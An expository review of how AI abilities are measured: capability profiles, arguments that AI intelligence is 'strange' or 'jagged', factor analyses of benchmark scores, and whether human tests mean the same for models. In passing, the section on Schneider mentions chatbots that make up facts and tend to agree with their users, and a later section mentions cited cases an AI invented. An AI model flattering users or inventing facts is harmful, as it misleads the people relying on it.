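The lists disagree, which supports the objection that a system's profile depends on which abilities somebody chose to include. Zhou and colleagues adapted their list from an earlier one of 14 capabilities, which drew on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. They kept the seven broad abilities that apply to text, split some of them and added knowledge. They reply to the objection that the list can be extended and that each dimension has to be general and distinct from the others. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of ADeLe's secondary authors, anticipates the addition of propensities, which concern what a system tends to do. Zhou and colleagues also concede that every such list is "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand it.

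Zhou and colleagues count two dimensions as distinct if someone could write a task that is high on one and low on the other. This shows that the two concepts differ, but it doesn't show that AI systems can be good at one and bad at the other. Extracting factors from scores would base the dimensions on data about the systems, but they object that the factors change when new models join the sample.

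A second objection is that language models rate the tasks used to test language models. GPT-4o, for example, might rate a question as easy because it can answer that question easily. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies rubrics that people wrote, and that its own abilities aren't being measured when it does so. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of five people, who rated a sample of 900 cases, three people to each case, and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The five raters had co-written the study, however, so people unfamiliar with the rubrics might agree less with GPT-4o.

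The predictions are better evidence, since arbitrary ratings would not predict success on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks, as one would expect if the ratings reflected its own difficulties. But Llama-3.1-405B was almost as predictable (0.87 against 0.88), so any such effect is probably small. Unreliable ratings seem a more serious problem than circular ones. Even for the 16 abilities that Prunty and colleagues kept, the correlation between their two raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

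Even a more reliable rater would be judging what a task demands of a person. Prunty and colleagues point out, for example, that people rely on planning and practised skills to write code, while an AI system may succeed by matching statistical patterns. A task could then be easy for a system that lacks the ability the task supposedly requires, or hard for one that has it. They concede that their framework alone can't resolve this problem, and that researchers will have to compare its predictions with what happens when organisations use the systems.

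## The case that AI ability fits no fixed list of dimensions

Someone has to choose the weights in a single scale of intelligence and the abilities listed in a profile. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that no choice is the correct one. They reject the linear model, their term for the view that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, for example, describe AI as progressing from narrow systems, such as chess programs, to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence.

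Others had already criticized this view. According to the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed five common fallacies about progress in AI, including the assumption that a chess computer's intelligence and a person's lie on a continuum.

### The argument from arbitrary weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

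1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. No way of sorting them into types, or of weighting the types, is privileged over all the others.
4. Any single scale of general intelligence is therefore arbitrary.

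The first premise is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they thought simplicity could supply the weights. Leike and Hutter's objection to those weights is good support for the third premise, at least for that formula.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also imagine a measure that sorts tasks into types, weights the types and combines a system's results into one score. The formula might penalise incompetence at important tasks, so that brilliance elsewhere can't make up for it. A system might score 3.56 on one such formula, Model X, but there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. For example, a measure that leaves out vision ignores much of human cognition and AI research, since recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing. Including vision, though, requires choosing its weight relative to, say, verbal puzzles.

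Using human abilities as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. People learn language easily, but they have little working memory and reason poorly about abstract propositions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that faulting a self-driving car for being bad at chess is like a dolphin faulting people for being bad at echolocation.

The argument still allows many useful rankings. It rules out only a ranking that is correct whatever people want the systems for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest, so a hospital that knows what it needs can justify its own weights. Weights also don't affect the order of two systems when one is better at everything. The six models that Prunty and colleagues tested had profiles of broadly the same shape at different overall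 levels, so different weights would probably rank them in much the same order.

### How much the weights matter

Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly concede that the problem depends on how strongly abilities correlate. They say a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak".

Take ten tests, each with a variance of 1, and let every pair correlate at r. One researcher adds up the scores on five of the tests, and another adds up the scores on the other five. As in the earlier example of five tests, the variance of each composite is 5 + 20r. There are 25 pairs with one test from each composite, so the covariance between the composites is 25r. Dividing this by the variance gives

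correlation between the composites = 25r / (5 + 20r) = 5r / (1 + 4r)

The last column below shows how often the two researchers would disagree about which of two randomly chosen systems is better, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| Correlation between tests (r) | Correlation between composites | Pairs of systems ranked differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 19% |
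| 0.2 | 0.56 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

When r is 0.8, the researchers agree on about nine pairs in ten, even though they have no test in common. When r is 0.2, they agree on just over two-thirds of pairs, so the choice of tests matters a lot.

Using more tests also makes the composites correlate more strongly. With 50 tests each and r still at 0.2, the composites correlate at 0.93 and the researchers disagree about only 12% of pairs. This is a problem for Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who treat the huge number of dimensions as a reason no single scale can work. If the dimensions all correlate positively, even weakly, having more of them makes the weights matter less.

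Adding tests does not make composite scores agree if abilities fall into separate clusters. Suppose one researcher uses five language tests and another uses five driving tests, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.2 between the groups. The two composites then correlate at only 5/21, or about 0.24, and adding more tests of the same two kinds cannot raise this above 0.25. Somebody has to decide how much driving counts relative to language, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of choice arbitrary.

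Language models are closer to the first case, since their scores on different benchmarks correlate at about 0.7 in the figures from Krakauer and Epoch AI. Systems of very different designs can't take the same tests, so nobody can calculate the correlation for them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's evidence for weak correlations is of mixed quality. They cite animal species that are excellent at a few tasks and poor at many others, which is fair evidence about differences between kinds of mind. For differences between people, they rely on Howard Gardner, whose theory of separate intelligences fits badly with the positive correlations that psychologists regularly find between mental abilities. Their argument is therefore strong against ranking a chess program, a self-driving car and a chatbot on one scale, but much weaker against ranking chatbots on one.

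### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest asking how similar a system is to us instead of how high it ranks on a scale. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it thinks like us, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. Familiarity also depends on who "we" are. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it also uses the same underlying mechanisms. A chatbot that passes for a person in conversation could be outwardly familiar while working in a completely different way.

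Strange intelligence is intelligence with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike the human one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest kind people have met so far, because it has a different architecture, did not evolve and gets its goals from its makers. They expect it to combine superhuman abilities with errors few people would make, sometimes within a single domain.

In an earlier blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), Schwitzgebel credits the idea to Chilson's then unpublished work and adds that she was not the first to use the phrase. His example is AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go four games to one in 2016. Moves that experts found bizarre helped it win, but in the game it lost, it made mistakes that experts know to avoid. Schwitzgebel argues that the world is too complex for any finite thinker to manage without shortcuts, so a system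 whose shortcuts differ from ours will succeed and fail in different places.

The paper also builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "strict AGI" for AI that matches the cognitive abilities of a normal human (*From LLMs to the Global Brain*, 2024). She calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with significant deficits. They can draw on much of the internet to answer a query, but they make up facts and tend to agree with their users. Their makers would have to reduce some of their abilities to turn them into strict AGI, which they have no reason to do. AI could therefore become superintelligent without ever resembling a person, in which case anyone waiting for a humanlike stage as a warning would miss the transition.

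Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this but go further. Schneider's point is compatible with a single scale, since hikers who take different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They also point out that many autistic people object to the idea of the "savant", which has fed stereotypes about them.

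### What one failure or one high score can prove

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure on a test does not by itself disprove high general ability. People fall for optical illusions, but nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but it may still be very good at recognising most things.

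This is right about single failures, but the paper doesn't specify how many failures, or of what kind, would count against a system. The point also matters less to someone deciding whether to use the system, because a strange error in a drug dose is just as harmful when a highly intelligent system makes it.

The second conclusion is that a high score on one type of test does not show broad ability. In people, a high IQ score may go with other abilities, but an AI system can be good at the puzzles without having them. This warning is sound for IQ tests but would be too strong as a general rule about benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' index, for example, predicted METR's time horizons well. How far a good score generalises depends on how closely performance on the tested tasks correlates with performance on untested ones in systems of that kind.

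No one seems to have replied directly to the paper yet. The closest opposing position came out at almost the same time. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) notes that the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues think they do. In a passage in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the four write that the machines Turing envisioned have arrived "in a form both more alien and more human than anyone imagined". Both sides accept that AI is unlike us in some ways. They disagree about whether a system can be said to have reached general intelligence, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel think general intelligence has many dimensions and no definitive threshold.

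### Jagged intelligence

AI researchers had already noticed the uneven abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, called them "jagged intelligence". His example was a model that could solve complex maths problems but answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, says the term probably comes from a 2023 paper on a "jagged technological frontier", which its co-author Ethan Mollick mentioned within minutes of Karpathy's post.

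Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" (quoted in The Indian Express). His contrast is compatible with the high correlations between AI benchmarks, because a benchmark score is an average over many questions. Two models' averages can rise together across benchmarks while each model still fails at odd individual questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) builds a formal model around this possibility. A system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because its users can't tell where its errors are concentrated.

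Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders explain in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that people mostly make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing. A language model's mistakes do not cluster around particular topics. It might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to state that cabbages eat goats, and its wrong answers are worded as confidently as its correct ones.

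Ordinary safeguards assume that mistakes follow a human pattern. A manager who knows that a new employee is weak at tax law can check the tax work and trust the rest. This approach fails with an AI system if its mistakes are spread evenly across subjects and come without any sign of doubt. Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make more humanlike errors by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. They also suggest asking a model the same question in several wordings and combining the answers. A person would find the repetition annoying, but this isn't a problem with a model.

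Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025, and later evidence suggests that AI errors are less random than they look. Zhou and colleagues' ratings predict fairly well which questions a model will get right, and GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam were concentrated in a few question families. Neither result shows that AI errors cluster by topic as human errors do, so users could still find them hard to foresee. Schneier and Sanders also acknowledge that people share some of the models' odd behavior. For example, people answer opinion polls differently when the questions are reworded, just as models respond differently when prompts are reworded.

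### Whether an uneven profile is still a profile

Defenders of profiles can accept nearly all of this. A system that is superb at mathematics and poor at everyday reasoning has a high level on one dimension and a low level on another, and profiles are meant to show such differences. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the related point that many theories of machine intelligence allow for radically non-human systems but still compare them with people on reasoning, planning or learning.

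Chilson and Schwitzgebel would probably answer that ability is also uneven within each domain. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives an example from elementary maths. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't change the total, so he has 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems included such irrelevant details. A single level for "mathematics" would not have predicted this, because the arithmetic is the same with or without the detail about size.

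A finer profile might have predicted this failure. ADeLe rates how much a task requires picking out relevant information, and the remark about size raises that demand. But if researchers add a dimension after every surprising failure, the list never ends, and a profile with a separate entry for each question would predict nothing about new questions. A profile also predicts only how often a system fails at a given level of demand. A system with an ability of 4 and a curve with a slope of 1 should fail about 5% of tasks at level 1, but the curve doesn't identify which ones.

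*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) examines such failures in a small network whose task has a known structure. The network receives a board of records and must predict the category of the next board. A correct prediction requires a sum from the current board and a "mode" carried over from earlier boards. In learning to predict, the network also learned to compute the sums, but only unevenly, and this unevenness explained some but not all of its failures. Failures within a single task can therefore come partly from uneven skill at its intermediate steps. In a large model, however, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model carries them out.

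The dispute is therefore partly about how well a fixed list of dimensions can predict failures on tasks not used to build the predictor. ADeLe's ratings predict these failures well enough that profiles can be useful even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, but the ratings still miss many of them.

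## What the statistics of test scores show

Researchers can also estimate the number of dimensions from test scores instead of choosing it in advance. They collect the results of many models on many tests, then use factor or component analysis to find the smallest number of dimensions that reproduces the correlations between scores. The result still depends on which models and tests they include, and it covers only language models.

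### One factor or several

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The factors account for 82% of the variance but reproduce the correlations between task scores poorly. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and should normally reach at least 0.9, was 0.70. A second method that copes better with small samples produced much the same three groups of tasks.

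In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed a much larger sample of 591 language models on 12 tests. They expected to find four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, with a general factor above them. That statistical model failed because it gave impossible negative values for some variances. A model with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably after they allowed three pairs of tests to be related for other reasons. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. However, nine of the 12 tests came from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and the three knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were hardly separate tests.

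More recent studies also find one large dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's first component accounts for about half, and Krakauer's for 90% before he removes the trend over time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, has the largest sample, with 4,395 models. An ordinary factor analysis of its scores gives one factor that accounts for 72% of the variance the tests share.

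| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis | Three factors, the largest with 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Factor analysis | General factor with 66%, plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Component analysis | First component with about half, second borderline |
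| Krakauer | 39, of which 19 had complete scores on five benchmarks | 14 benchmarks, of which five in the main analysis | Component analysis | First component with 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | Factor analysis, with and without model size | One factor with 72% of shared variance, or three large ones after rescaling the scores |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable. Burnell and colleagues' largest factor has only 33% partly because they rotated the factors, a standard step that spreads the shared variance over clusters of tests to make each factor easier to interpret. The average correlation between tests is a fairer basis for comparison. If k tests have an average correlation of r, the first principal component's share of the variance is at least

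(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, so the first principal component would have explained at least 58% of the variance. For Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, the average was 0.73, which gives at least 75%. The factors for comprehension and reasoning also correlate at 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other much, even though one found three factors and the other found one.

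Scores on different tests also correlate more strongly across language models than across people, for whom the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac attribute part of this to the length of their tests. Half had 300 questions or more, so luck had little effect on the scores. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. They also point out that none of their tests covered spatial ability, which makes the set narrower than a good set of tests for people and probably inflates the general factor.

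The number of factors an analysis finds also depends on sample size. To decide how many to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which compares each component with those from random or shuffled scores. Shuffling removes any relation between tests, so a real component should be larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. In Krakauer's data, the first component always passes and the second never does. But none of these analyses had more than 22 models, and it is easy to miss a real second factor in a sample that small. With 4,395 models, Kearns found support for five factors.

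Epoch AI's second component is only borderline on this test. It has positive weights on benchmarks that involve operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's emphasis on agents and coding, so the second dimension may reflect what a company chose to work on. Many scores were also missing from the analysis, and Epoch AI filled them in with estimates from the five most similar models, which could have made the main pattern look more regular than it is.

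### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the first component grew stronger until early 2024 and then weakened as developers began to specialise. He groups the models by release date and analyses each group on four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval for programming. The first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the following six months, and 64% from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived.

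The 64% comes from four models, which is too few to show anything about the structure of ability. If the scores on two tests are unrelated, their squared correlation in a sample of n models still averages 1/(n − 1) by chance. For four models that is 1/3, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.58 in either direction. The first component of four such tests would account for between 50% and 67% of the variance on average, so one could expect 64% from chance alone. The 64% is also compatible with a strong general factor that happens to look weak in these four models. Even with seven models, shuffled scores give a share above 64% about one time in twenty.

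The second eigenvalue Krakauer gives for this period, 1.88, is too high as well. Four rescaled tests have a total variance of 4. The first component accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves 1.44 for all the others combined. He seems to have mixed two ways of calculating variance (dividing by the number of models and dividing by one less), and correcting for this gives 1.41. He does say that the second factor in this period is only a description and that four models can't confirm it.

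Krakauer considers another comparison better supported. On five benchmarks, including the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, the share fell from 92% in the period up to March 2024 to 77% in the six months after it. Each figure comes from seven models, and both are well above what shuffled scores produce. He concludes that the models really became more different in kind, because a few months is too short for general progress to distort the result.

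However, with only seven models, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.99. Averaging over ten pairs of benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only somewhat because all ten use the same models, so the share may not have fallen at all.

Even a real fall in the first component's share of the variance would not necessarily mean that models had become more specialised. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part with a variance of 4 and a part specific to that test with a variance of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 4/5, and the first component of five tests accounts for 84% of the variance. If the models' general ability is spread half as widely, the general part has a variance of 1, the correlation falls to 1/2, and the first component accounts for 60%, although the abilities are related in the same way as before. Something like this probably happened, because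 the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ.

One of Krakauer's two further arguments for specialisation is that adding DeepSeek V3 to the sample rotates the first component by 6.4 degrees. He takes this as a sign that being generally intelligent now means something different for a model. But the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the component's weights hardly changed.

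He also removes the first component from the scores of all 19 models. Seven of the ten correlations then become negative, and the average is −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the negative average follows from the arithmetic. The first component has nearly equal weights on the five benchmarks, so removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to roughly zero. A model that is above zero on some benchmarks has to be below zero on others, and the correlations must average about −1/4 whatever the models are like. With only the time trend removed, all ten correlations are at least 0.47.

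The arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs remain positive, though. MATH correlates with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). These pairs may reflect two narrower abilities beneath the general factor, one for difficult reasoning and one for carrying out routine steps.

### Whether the general factor is just model size

Larger models tend to do better at most things, so Kearns suspects that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. In his sample, the average correlation between subtasks is 0.64. It falls to 0.48 after he subtracts the score expected from each model's size, so size explains some of the positive manifold but leaves a good deal unexplained.

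His main contribution is a factor analysis that includes size as an influence on ability:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score = sum of (loading × ability) + error peculiar to the subtask

Each of the five abilities has its own w, and each subtask has a loading on every ability. The transformation converts the scores so that a logistic curve becomes a straight line, and it allows for the marks a model would get by guessing. A subtask may have quirks, such as oddly worded instructions, and without the error term the analysis would treat their effects as ability.

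Kearns compares versions of the statistical model with and without size. On the transformed scores, the comparative fit index is 0.984 without size and 0.978 with it, so including size makes the fit slightly worse. But including size lowers the Akaike information criterion from 222,038 to 218,743, which is an improvement. This criterion balances how probable a model makes the data against the number of values estimated. The improvement is good evidence that size helps predict scores, but it doesn't show that the general factor consists only of size.

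Kearns nevertheless calls the general factor illusory, because no factor dominates when the analysis includes size. The three largest factors then account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, whereas the largest factor in the ordinary analysis accounts for 72%. But transforming the scores without including size gives 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor disappears because of the transformation, and size makes almost no difference. The factors in both versions may also correlate with one another, in which case a general factor could still explain those correlations.

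His test on held-out tasks is a better way to compare the methods. He leaves out one of the 19 subtasks, estimates each model's abilities from the other 18, and uses the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask to learn how those abilities relate to it. He then predicts the top 20%. The average squared error on the transformed scale was 1.156 for his method, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for model size alone.

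Krakauer's method did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference is not statistically significant. About 70% of the gap in the averages comes from a single subtask, on working out when an event could have happened. The poor result for size alone is more informative, because scores on other tests predict a new score much better than the number of parameters does. Whatever the tests have in common therefore includes more than size. The method would also be hard to apply to many leading models, because their developers do not publish the number of parameters, and Krakauer could find it for only 13 of his 39 models.

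### Why a strong first component has several possible causes

The first component is strong in nearly all these studies, but at least four things could produce it. One ability may underlie the scores, the models may have learned from much the same data, later models may be better at everything, and developers may be working on every benchmark at once. More than one of these is probably true, and the correlations alone can't show how much each contributes.

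Shared training data can make scores on different tests correlate, but only if models differ in how much they learn from it. If all models had learned equally well from identical data, their scores would not differ and there would be nothing to correlate. But developers use similar mixtures of text in different amounts and with different success. A model that learns more from such a mixture will improve at law, medicine and arithmetic together, even if nothing it learns about law helps it with arithmetic.

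Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" explanations differ mainly in whether they appeal to one underlying ability or to many separate efforts. The history of AI contains examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, so the work on it produced no general ability. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word in fairly unselected web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

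Developers now spend heavily on specialised training material, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent explanation than the pattern in the Claude models, because a developer who could improve every skill at once would have less reason to buy such material. However, training in those simulated workplaces might also improve other skills. If the contingent explanation is right, models will keep improving across the board only as long as developers can pay for progress on each skill.

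All these studies also share the statistical problem that models are not independent draws from a population. Developers build each model to improve on its predecessors and, as Krakauer adds, often know which benchmarks it will be tested on. Many models are also closely related. The leaderboard Kearns used lists 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, and much of it is public models that somebody has trained a little further.

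If a sample contained hundreds of slightly altered copies of two models, nearly every correlation would be close to 1 or −1. If one of the two were better at everything, the first component would account for almost all the variance, even though the evidence amounted to a single comparison. Ilić and Gignac tried to reduce this problem by removing near-duplicates, which took them from 3,862 models to 591. They identified near-duplicates partly by comparing the models' names, so relatives with different names could remain. Their results hardly changed when they kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, which suggests that exact copies had little effect but is weaker evidence about relatives.

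### What would separate the explanations

Comparing models of the same date removes the effect of general progress. Krakauer's seven models were released close together, from April to September 2024, and their first component still accounts for 77% of the variance on five benchmarks. Shuffled scores reach that level only about once in 10,000 tries, so the pattern isn't only due to later models being better at everything. But companies that release models in the same months also use similar data and compete for the same customers, so this comparison doesn't rule out the other three explanations.

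Tests of something no developer has trained for would help more. If the deep explanation is right, scores on these tests should correlate with scores on the usual benchmarks about as strongly as the benchmarks correlate with one another.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind using three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, Raven's matrices, the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. In the second, they search through boxes without needlessly reopening any, and in the third, they work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which favours the deep explanation.

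Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, however, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. Abstract reasoning about images could be largely separate from the other abilities tested, but with ten models, a result of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The tests may also be familiar to the models, because psychologists have used them for decades and the picture puzzles come from a public dataset.

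The most direct test for a common ability would be to train several copies of one model, each on a different skill, and then measure all the skills in every copy. If training on programming raised scores in law and spatial reasoning nearly as much as in programming, that would be strong evidence for a common ability. If only programming improved, the abilities would be separate for a developer's purposes. Because all the copies start from the same model, differences in age or original training data could not explain the result.

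Burnell and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of this kind because some of their models had instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests and answer questions. Across all 29 models, tuning correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). Its correlation with comprehension was 0.23, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

Comparing models from the same family is somewhat cleaner. The smallest GPT-3 model, ada, scored −0.51 on the language-modelling factor, while its tuned counterpart scored −4.00. Their reasoning scores were almost the same. For the largest model, davinci, the later of two tuned versions scored higher than the original on all three factors, and its reasoning score rose from −0.02 to 3.58. These are not controlled experiments, because the tuned davinci model came out two and a half years after the original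 and may differ from it in other ways. But they suggest that whether training for one purpose damages another ability could depend on a model's size, in which case neither the deep nor the contingent explanation would hold for all language models.

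## Whether a score means the same thing in different systems

All of these statistics assume that a test measures the same thing in every system that takes it. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. It holds if test-takers with equal ability have equal expected scores, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check for it when they give an existing test to a new group of people, and there is more reason to check when the new group is language models.

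A pass on the bar exam, which law graduates in the United States usually need before they can practise, may not mean the same thing for a language model as for a person. The exam covers only part of a lawyer's work and doesn't test, for instance, whether candidates check that a case exists before they cite it. This does little harm with people, because anyone who has learned enough law to pass has almost certainly learned that too, but a language model might know the law and still invent cases. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, worry that publicity about models' bar exam results leads people to trust them too much. They mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. The lawyers may never have heard of the exam results, but the exam wouldn't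 reveal that a system invents cases.

A simple equation shows what has to be equal:

expected score = intercept + loading × ability

The intercept is the expected score at an ability of zero, and the loading is the number of points that each unit of ability adds. Suppose people have an intercept of 20 and a loading of 10, while language models have an intercept of 60 and a loading of 5 because they have memorised many of the rules. A score of 80 then means an ability of 6 in a person and 4 in a model. A gain of 10 points means twice as much improvement in ability for the model as for the person.

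Invariance can also fail between two models. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues point out that a developer could raise a model's average score by training it further on law, and that it would be absurd to call this an increase in general intelligence.

### Exams and intelligence tests

Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers look for differences in the pattern of answers. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* quotes a 1979 definition under which a question is unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to get it right, whatever their group. In practice, "the same ability" usually means the same score on the rest of the test.

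In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied this check to a school chemistry test and the quantitative section of a university entrance exam. They compared students with six chatbots, each of which took both tests 20 times. On the chemistry test, the chatbots averaged 76% and the students 71%, but the two groups did well on different questions. On one question, 92% of the students and 48% of the chatbot runs were correct, while on another, 55% of the students and 100% of the chatbot runs were. After matching students and chatbot runs by their scores on the other questions, the researchers found that the two groups still performed differently on 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions.

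The statistical tests count 20 runs of one chatbot as if they were 20 different students, which overstates the evidence about chatbots in general. But for these six chatbots, gaps of more than 40 percentage points on single questions are too large to be due to sampling chance. A teacher who knows that a student scored 75% can guess fairly well which questions the student got wrong, but the same guess about one of these chatbots would often be wrong.

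Intelligence tests raise a similar problem. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models have reached top human levels of verbal comprehension on a standard adult intelligence test, yet they often fail when a reasoning task is changed slightly, and people handle such changes much better. Researchers sometimes have to change a test to give it to a model. In the box-searching test that Haznitrama and colleagues used, people have to remember which boxes they have opened. The models received a written record of their past moves because they retain nothing between requests. The researchers concede that this removes the memory component, which is a serious change to a test of working memory.

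### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have studied the structure of answers most closely in personality questionnaires. These have no right answers, so the findings may not apply to tests of ability, but the findings show how a test can produce plausible scores without measuring what it measures in people.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) compared three models' answers to a personality questionnaire with those of about a million people who had taken it online. These questionnaires include opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. The models often agreed with both. On a five-point scale, the average bias towards agreeing was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, though 11%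 of people had a bias at least as large as GPT-4's. On another questionnaire, people's answers sorted the questions into five groups, one for each personality trait, but no model's answers did.

A program that gives the same answer to every question scores near the middle of the scale, because its answers to opposite statements cancel out. Human averages are also near the middle, so average scores can completely hide the difference.

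In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) tried to test invariance formally. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. GPT-4 Turbo answered some questions identically every time, which left no variation to analyse. For GPT-3.5, the expected six-factor structure produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 the calculation did not converge. The formal test requires the structure to fit each group first, so they couldn't run it. The questionnaire may be partly at fault, because the structure also fitted the human answers poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.75.

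Both studies treat repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people. Some of the variation between those answers is random, and random variation would not form five or six traits even if models did differ on those traits.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, avoid this problem by treating each of 50 models as one test-taker. They gave the models 45 questionnaires on subjects as different as empathy, values and well-being, and found one component that accounts for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. This component partly reflects how readily a model agrees with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how far the model avoids socially desirable answers. Two models could therefore get different scores for empathy because one is more willing to claim an inner life. The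 analysis includes no human answers to the same questionnaires, so it can't show how different the structure of human responses would be.

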